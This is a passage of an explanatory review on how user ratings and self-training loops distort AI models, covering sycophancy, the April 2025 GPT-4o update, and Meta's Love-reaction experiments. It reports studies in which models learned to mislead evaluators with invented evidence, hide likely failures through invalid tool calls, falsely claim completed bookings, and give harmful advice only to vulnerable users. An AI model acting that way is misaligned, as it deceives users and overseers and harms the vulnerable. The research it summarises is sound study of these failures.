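An older library can still work correctly while a newer one gains popularity faster. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to write Python programs, without telling them which library to use. The models used pandas, a data-analysis library from 2010, in 58% of tasks. They never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 whose following on the code-sharing site GitHub was growing twice as fast. When asked for a web server, they used Flask, from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%.

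Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, choosing FastAPI more often than Flask, 48% to 39%, so a preference for the older option isn't inevitable. An established library may also be the better choice, since it has more documentation and more users to find its faults. Twist and colleagues warn of a cycle in which models learn from their own output and the range of libraries keeps shrinking, but they measured only the models' choices.

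In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The models succeeded more often in widely used languages than in rare ones. This could lead developers to choose popular languages even more often, which would give later models even more code in those languages to learn from. Gu and colleagues call their results consistent with such a loop, but they leave open how much AI adds to the advantages popular languages already had.

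There is also evidence against a steady narrowing. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined code changes that AI agents had proposed to real projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library, but the libraries they added varied widely. The agents specified a version constraint for three-quarters of the new libraries, which is good practice but doesn't show that the version was current.

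### From suggested code back to training data

Outdated suggestions can sustain themselves only if they reach the data that later models learn from. AI-written code does reach public repositories. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise such code and ran it on 80 million GitHub contributions. They estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions added by US contributors, up from none in 2020.

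Daniotti and colleagues did not examine whether those functions were outdated, but they found that developers who used more AI also tried more new libraries. At the 30% level of use, developers tried 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations. The study compared developers with themselves at other times, a design that Daniotti and colleagues caution isn't ideal for establishing cause. The result still counts against the idea that AI simply keeps developers with the tools they already know.

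Meanwhile, one important source of fresh human answers has shrunk. Programmers asked about new releases and unfamiliar errors on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and developers trained models on the replies. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) made an early estimate that ChatGPT had reduced posting there by 15.6%, based on a comparison with four similar sites.

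The decline has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the level the earlier trend predicted. Questions declined for all 30 languages, and generally fastest for those that already had the most.

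The share of Python questions that Han and colleagues classed as basic fell from 33% to under 7%, while the share they classed as advanced rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions disappeared mainly from topics that already had plenty of material. Models have learned the most about these topics, and when one of them changes, they probably also have the most outdated answers to unlearn. A simple question such as "Why does this function now give a warning?" used to leave a public correction with a date on it, but programmers are now more likely to ask an assistant.

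If so, some of the new evidence is now in the assistant's own logs, where the reply may be an old answer with a new date. Companies have other sources, including official documentation, release notes and licensed data, and OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024. Han and colleagues measured the loss of public questions but not its effect on any model, so their work also covers only one step in the cycle.

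Only Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran the full cycle as an experiment, feeding a model's output back into its training. In each round, a code model wrote programs, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on that selection. They compared three policies: no review, fixed outside checks such as whether the program compiles, and review by the model itself. Under all three, the models solved fewer programming problems at the end than at the start. The outside checks sometimes slowed the decline. When the model judged its own programs with a simple yes or no, it approved more and more of them while their correctness fell.

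The experiment measured programs that fail, not programs that use outdated functions, and this affects which filter to choose. Song and colleagues describe review as multiplying each program's share of the training data by its chance of acceptance, as the odds model does. A deprecated function still compiles and runs, so it passes a compile check as readily as its replacement, and k stays at 1. To lower k, a filter would have to compare each function with the library's current documentation, as Sharma and colleagues' program compares version numbers with the registry.

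## Who leaves feedback, and how missing ratings distort the picture

Few topics have an official registry that a program can check answers against, so many companies rely on users' ratings instead. Most users never give one, and ratings are often "missing not at random", which means that the chance of a missing rating depends on how good the answer was, the very thing the company wants to measure. For example, a bad answer may annoy people enough to click a button they would otherwise ignore. By contrast, if a logging fault deleted half the ratings at random, the other half would still give about the right average.

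Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 are good. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The company receives 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so only 29% of the ratings are positive, even though 80% of the answers were good. With a million answers, the share would still be about 29%, and the larger sample would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

### Weighting each rating by its response rate

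Statisticians correct surveys for this problem with inverse-probability weighting, which multiplies each response by one divided by the probability of receiving it. Here, each thumbs up counts as 1/0.01 = 100 answers and each thumbs down as 1/0.10 = 10. That gives 80 × 100 = 8,000 good answers and 200 × 10 = 2,000 bad ones, so the estimated share of good answers is 80%, which matches the true figure.

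The calculation requires separate response rates for good and bad answers, which the company can't get from its logs. The logs show that users rated 2.8% of all answers, but to calculate a rate for each group, the company would have to know which of the unrated answers were good.

Now suppose that only 4,000 of the 10,000 answers were good, and that users rated 2% of those and 3.3% of the 6,000 bad ones. The company again receives 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, but the true quality is 40%. The company cannot tell from the ratings alone which case is real. They are consistent with any true quality between 0.8% and 98%, because they only show that at least 80 answers were good and at least 200 were bad.

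A short formula shows what is missing. If the odds are the number of good answers per bad answer, then

true odds = observed odds × (response rate for bad answers / response rate for good answers).

The observed odds of a good answer are 80/200 = 0.4. If bad answers are ten times as likely as good ones to get a rating, the true odds are 4, or 80% good. If they are 1.67 times as likely, the true odds are 0.67, or 40% good.

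A change in ratings can be more informative than their level. As long as the ratio between the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users stays the same, a doubling of the observed odds of satisfaction means the true odds have doubled too. But the ratio may shift when the company redesigns its feedback buttons or attracts different users.

### Who gives ratings

Published response rates are low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated 0.6% of turns over nine weeks. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users rated fewer than 2% of the reports written by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. NVIDIA's rate of roughly 5% is high by comparison, while Love reactions at Meta had a rate of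 about 0.1%.

People also differ widely in how often they give feedback. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 60% of users filed negative reports on fewer than one in every 1,000 recommended videos they saw, while about 4% did so on at least one in 100. Someone who reports one video in 50 contributes as many reports as 20 people who watch the same number of videos and each report one in 1,000.

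Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about why they don't give chatbots better feedback. Many of the experienced users dealt with a bad answer by repeating the request, starting a new conversation, trying another chatbot or fixing the result themselves. Some checked answers only superficially when short of time. One held back feedback because they were "also learning" from the response. The five less experienced users tended to abandon the conversation, and most hadn't known they could give feedback.

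Sixteen interviews can identify reasons but can't show how common each one is. The researchers then built an interface that helps people give feedback, and 20 participants gave more and better feedback with it than with ChatGPT's standard interface. A higher response rate doesn't remove the distortion unless the feedback rates for good and bad answers move closer together.

People often assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings. Shukla and colleagues say this about NVIDIA's assistant, yet about 60% of the ratings it received were positive. Both can be true if most answers were good. If 80% were good, for instance, dissatisfied employees would have been 2.7 times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating.

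Ratings of Anthropic's Claude were even more positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 563,612 rated interactions, and 79.8% had a thumbs up. That figure doesn't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to leave a rating. If users were satisfied with 95% of all interactions, dissatisfied users were nearly five times as likely as satisfied users to rate. If users were satisfied with only 60%, satisfied users were 2.6 times as likely as dissatisfied users to rate.

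The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 81.7% in April 2025 to 83.7% in October. Better answers could explain this, but so could dissatisfied users becoming 13% less likely to leave a rating, relative to satisfied users. Software development also made up a shrinking share of rated interactions, which may partly reflect what users chose to rate, according to the paper.

### Filling the gap with assumed response rates

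Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate the true quality of answers by adding assumptions about how users respond. Their program groups conversations by topic, then estimates each topic's share of good answers and how often users rate good and bad ones. For topics with few ratings, it also uses data from the other topics. It then combines the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of traffic instead of its share of ratings.

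To test this, the researchers needed answers of known quality, so they took 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers that GPT-4 has scored from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as good, and 62.5% of the answers met that standard. They left out about half of the answers because the prompts fitted none of the 18 topics the program found.

They then simulated the users. In each topic, good answers received a rating 2% to 12% of the time. Bad answers were more likely to receive one, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. These are the resulting errors, in percentage points:

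| Maximum ratio of response rates, bad to good | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by topic | Model with assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. Weighting by topic is a form of inverse-probability weighting that uses one response rate per topic. It corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users within a topic leaving ratings more often than satisfied ones.

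The last column assumes that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, with a wide margin around both numbers. Without these assumptions, four versions of the model were off by 22 to 33 points at the 10-to-1 setting because, as in the earlier example, the model has to estimate three unknown numbers from only two counts per topic. When the response rates were equal, the assumptions made the estimates worse, because the model corrected for a skew that wasn't there.

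Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the 10-to-1 test with 50 random sets of simulated feedback. The model's 95% interval contained the true quality every time, but it was typically 40 points wide. A simpler version that did not distinguish between satisfied and dissatisfied users gave intervals about 6 points wide, none of which contained the true quality.

A simulation can show that a method works if users behave as assumed, but it can't show that real users behave that way. The assumed rate of 7% is exactly the middle of the simulation's 2% to 12% range, and a real company couldn't count on its assumption matching so well. The simulated users also never mistook a bad answer for a good one.

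For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the assumed rates from the company's own rating counts, provisionally assuming that half of the answers are good. These starting values imply a quality of 50% whatever the counts are, so in the first example they would imply 5,000 good answers instead of 8,000. The researchers argue that the wide margins cover this uncertainty, and they recommend comparing the result with a small set of answers that people have judged for quality. A company can also ask a random sample of users for ratings, as a later section explains.

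Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a production system in which the ratings implied a quality of 34%, while a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that this earlier document has no public, reproducible test. Its core method is the simpler version whose intervals missed the true value in all 50 simulations. The gap between ratings and quality may well have been large, but the 83% estimate is weak evidence of its size.

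### Signals from people who don't rate

Users also give implicit feedback when they rephrase a question, edit the result, follow a link or leave. These signals are more common than ratings, but they still come from only a sample of users.

Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of developers' messages, reasoning that a message often contains a reaction to the previous answer. The model classified about 8% of turns as positive or negative, 13 times as many as had a rating. Around 7% of all turns were negative and only 1% positive.

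A third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so the method could learn nothing from them. In the benefits example, an employee who reads "12 weeks", believes it and closes the window would be in that group. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones, so people who keep struggling with the assistant supply a large part of the data.

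Two of the researchers checked samples of the labels by hand and agreed with the program on 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. Because about three-quarters of all turns were labelled neutral, the program could have missed more reactions than it found. Nam and colleagues also caution that a developer may be happy with a subtly wrong answer or annoyed by a correct one.

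Feedback is harder to detect in general conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. More than half of these turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found 36% of the turns with feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none.

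Praise was rare, and it was a poor guide to quality. Users often gave it after a model complied with an inappropriate request, and some used it to encourage a model to do something harmful. A company that treated praise as a sign of success would train on some of these conversations.

The newer *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) used a better standard for comparison, the users' own reports of whether they were dissatisfied. It found that a user's next message only partly reveals dissatisfaction. A change from the user's earlier behaviour or writing style could be a useful clue.

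Clicks and departures are easier to count but also ambiguous. Haddad and colleagues used clicks on links to papers as their main measure of Asta's success, because clicks were a better predictor than ratings of whether users would return. But a reader may also click because a claim looks doubtful, and a reader who found everything in the report has no need to click. NVIDIA's team monitored repeated questions and abandoned sessions, although a session can also end early because the first answer was enough. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) also describes users who deliberately change what they view or skip to steer their recommendations.

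A model's training can also change which results are missing. When Cursor trained Composer on live use, its engineers at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call (a faulty request to read a file or run a command). According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

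Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Left alone, this would have sharply reduced the number of edits. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

### How missing feedback affects the next version

Topics with high response rates take up too much of the training data. Suppose the benefits assistant answers 1,000 questions about parental leave and 9,000 about everything else. Employees rate 5% of the leave answers, because leave matters a lot to them, and 0.5% of the rest. Leave then makes up 10% of the questions but 53% of the ratings. Engineers can correct the balance by weighting topics according to traffic, but they still have only 45 ratings for the other 9,000 answers.

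Distortion also arises when a company treats silence as satisfaction and keeps every answer without a thumbs down. In the first example, this filter removes 200 of the 2,000 bad answers and none of the good ones. In the odds model, k is therefore 0.9, and ten rounds would reduce the error rate from 20% to 8%. The second example produces the same ratings, but k is 0.97, and ten rounds would reduce the error rate only from 60% to 52%.

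Outdated answers are harder to remove because many users don't recognise them. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions about parental leave, 8,000 correctly and 2,000 with the outdated "12 weeks", and only one employee in ten has heard of the new rule. Employees who think an answer is right give it a thumbs up 1% of the time, and those who think it's wrong give it a thumbs down 10% of the time. If everyone accepts the correct answers, those answers get 80 thumbs up. The outdated ones get 20 thumbs down from people who know the new rule and 18 thumbs up from people who don't.

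Now 83% of the ratings are positive, which is close to the 80% of answers that were actually correct. Inverse-probability weighting with the correct response rates raises the estimate to 98%. That figure accurately estimates the share of answers employees believed, rather than the share that were correct.

The filter that keeps everything without a thumbs down now removes only 1% of the outdated answers. With k at 0.99, the error falls from 20% to 18% over ten rounds. If employees who remember the old rule gave a thumbs down to slightly more than 1% of the "16 weeks" answers, k would rise above 1 and the error would grow.

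Even when a user objects, a model acting as judge may reject the correction. Liu and colleagues compared models' first replies with the replies they gave after a complaint. A reward model preferred the later reply in 58% of comparisons when given the complaint, but in only 25% without it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models using written feedback resolved 9% to 32% more cases, yet model judges often preferred the versions made without it. The paper suggests that the feedback may contain information missing from the judges' weights.

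## What people reward when they rate an answer

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would measure whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were correct. People usually prefer correct answers, because they notice many of the errors in wrong ones. But some wrong answers please people more than the right ones do. When that happens, a filter based on ratings keeps wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and k rises above 1.

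A question about vacation days shows this better than the one about parental leave, where the right answer, 16 weeks, is also the better news. Suppose employees ask the benefits assistant whether unused vacation days carry over to the next year. They don't, but the assistant sometimes cheerfully replies that they do. If 90% of the employees who get the wrong answer approve of it, and 60% of those who get the right answer do, k is 1.5. Checked answers would then have to make up more than a third of the training data on this topic to eliminate the error.

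People may approve of a wrong answer because it agrees with them, sounds confident or is friendly, or because they cannot check it. Real answers often combine several of these features, so their effects are hard to separate.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it should correct them. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that human annotators and the models trained on their choices frequently preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes later experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, were more willing to use the model again and became more certain of their own views. In experiments about personal conflicts, participants also considered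 the sycophantic models less biased.

However, agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and, separately, to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time.

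| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, so the figures don't support the idea that people generally reward flattery.

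The preference was much stronger in some cases where agreement was wrong. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, they preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena gap means people chose the more agreeable answer at least 62% of the time when the two differed. If that answer was wrong, k would be at least 1.6 in Ferbach and colleagues' model with many candidates.

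An automatic judge can have the same preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose scoring instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that de-emphasised those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

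Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people like a more accurate assistant. They told one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, a second to be mildly agreeable and a third to be strongly agreeable, and gave a fourth no extra instructions. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9% of the questions, the version without extra instructions on 59.6%, and the strongly agreeable one on 8.7%.

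The researchers then asked 200 people to each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without extra instructions. Participants also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful than the others. The strongly agreeable version did no better than the one without extra instructions, perhaps because that one already agreed so often. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's advice, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly across the assistant's versions.

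Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, where there was often no right answer, so their results don't show that people knowingly chose wrong answers. The results also don't show whether participants disliked the disagreement or how the assistant expressed it. If they disliked how it was expressed, a friendlier correction might close much of the gap.

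But friendliness can affect accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially towards users who expressed vulnerability. The paper also found that people trusted an AI more when it seemed excited about what they said, but less when it showed other signs of sycophancy.

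### Errors that raters cannot see

A rater who wants to reward only correct answers can still reward a wrong one that looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects this error. RLHF is the training described earlier, in which a reward model stands in for human judges.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general Chatbot Arena choices. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how their evaluators checked code. They then paid 35 experienced readers and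 10 students with programming experience to judge 250 questions per task, with a bonus for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten.

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although correctness barely changed. They also accepted wrong outputs far more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
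|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If approval of correct outputs had stayed the same, k would have risen by 50% to 62%. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers overall, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's more thorough ones. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since the readers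 used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more right answers and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The size of the effect may differ for models with more than the seven billion parameters tested here, or for evaluators with more time, though few people spend even ten minutes checking a chatbot's answer before they give it a thumbs-up.

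Ratings of a live product show a similar problem, in that users gave bad ratings to harm they had noticed but not to false beliefs they still held. *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to find rated conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, judgments or actions, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion of surveillance. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice scored well below average.

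The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The paper also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into harmful replies, choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed how often they were harmful. The reward model therefore did not reproduce the users' apparent preference or correct for it.

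### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". Instead, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

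OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour wasn't acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

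OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Neither of its two accounts reports a test that removed one change at a time, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found such an effect. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

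Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the combined reward puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. The honest answer stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals.

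OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

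The A/B test was a weak check on this update in particular. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which all reflect what users like. A version trained partly to earn thumbs-up will probably do well on such a test even if its answers are no better.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests and introduce an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

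### What Meta's chatbot learned from Love reactions

An experiment at Meta shows cause and effect more clearly, because the researchers changed only the weight of the user signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this signal from the Love reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart. Because only about 0.1% of replies do, they raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%.

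They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward and 0.3 for a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgments. The weight of the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3:

| Result | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in a live A/B test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
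| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 19%. Replies became more cheerful without becoming noticeably longer, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score fell by about 5% at the lower Love weight and 16% at the higher one.

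At the higher weight, the model also learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they finish a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed gibberish, and again when the person wrote "ok". Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A filter that kept only replies with hearts would have a k of about 2 for "bye". Two rounds at that rate would raise its share from 0.72% to 2.8%, the same increase as in the experiment.

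The Love reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. The model also distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style. A reward like this would probably also give a low score to a correct "no" about vacation days.

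### Four biases in Meta's character ratings

Nie and colleagues found related problems when they trained models to predict the reactions of people chatting with Meta's AI characters. They tried several signals, including thumbs ratings, Love reactions and whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They reported four biases:

- Users often left clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction models favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
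- Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the models rewarded flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role play and image generation. A model could therefore predict a rating by recognising the activity, without assessing the reply.
- The models gave too much weight to the user's mood and satisfaction earlier in the conversation, and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

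Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team did not use the signals as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Trained annotators' preferences remained the main reward. The team used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies in rejection sampling.

Ranking limits the damage because it only selects among replies that an existing version has already written. In the Love experiment, the model went through roughly 10,000 training steps, and each one could move it further towards whatever earned a high score. Ranking doesn't remove the biases, though, because if the top-ranked reply flatters the user, it still enters the training data for the next version.

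### Training repeatedly on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen if a company optimised much harder for ratings. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to simulated users who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings before the next round.

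Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In simulated therapy, the model encouraged drug use, theft or violence when users wanted its support. When users asked about politics, it endorsed their views, however extreme. When users were unsure about a harmful action, it left out the drawbacks. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned one.

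The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave the harmful advice only to them. The odds model helps explain why such a small group can matter. Suppose k for harmful advice is 2 among the vulnerable users and 0.5 among everyone else. If the model can tell the groups apart, the odds of harmful advice double every round for the vulnerable users, even though an average over all users would suggest that the error is disappearing.

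Two countermeasures had limited success. Williams and colleagues first mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model's scores on standard safety tests improved, but its harmful behaviour decreased little. Most of the added examples probably concerned other situations. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather.

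Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

These experiments show what repeated training on ratings can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in products. Language models played all the users, and the researchers describe one of the settings as unrealistic. The vulnerable users' background text described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers left that description out. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

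### The case for listening to users

Paying expert raters doesn't by itself prevent these problems. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF preferred agreeable answers about as strongly as the public did in Chatbot Arena, and the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted wrong answers despite a bonus for finding them. Han and colleagues also note that annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not reflect what ordinary users need. An employee who asks about the leave rules, for example, knows better than an outside annotator whether the explanation made sense to them.

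Annotators also disagree. Nie and colleagues had three people judge the same pairs of replies and then trained reward models on their choices. The best model that scored replies individually matched the choice of one randomly selected annotator per pair 60.2% of the time, hardly better than the 59.0% of an untrained model. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it reached 71.0%, compared with 66.8% without training. Using paid raters does have one safeguard, according to Williams and colleagues, because the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

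User signals can also predict how users will receive a new version. Han and colleagues used their Love reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in Love reactions in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Love reactions were also somewhat linked to continued use. New users whose share of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

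The reward model therefore predicts Love reactions well, but not whether an answer is correct. None of the ten versions had trained directly on Love reactions. In the later experiment with three weights, predicted and actual Love reactions still rose together while helpfulness fell, so even accurate predictions did not reveal the loss. Han and colleagues recommend using the reward model for release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

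Ratings can also reveal faults that nobody anticipated. Even after the April incident, OpenAI called the thumbs signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A team can investigate the complaint without assuming the user is right.

For training, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. With a weighted sum, an unhelpful reply can still score well if it has enough predicted hearts. If the benefits company counted ratings only when an answer matched the policy document, they could help choose between a blunt "no" and a friendly one, but the assistant would get no reward for wrongly telling employees that their vacation days carry over.

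## What is lost when only successes are kept

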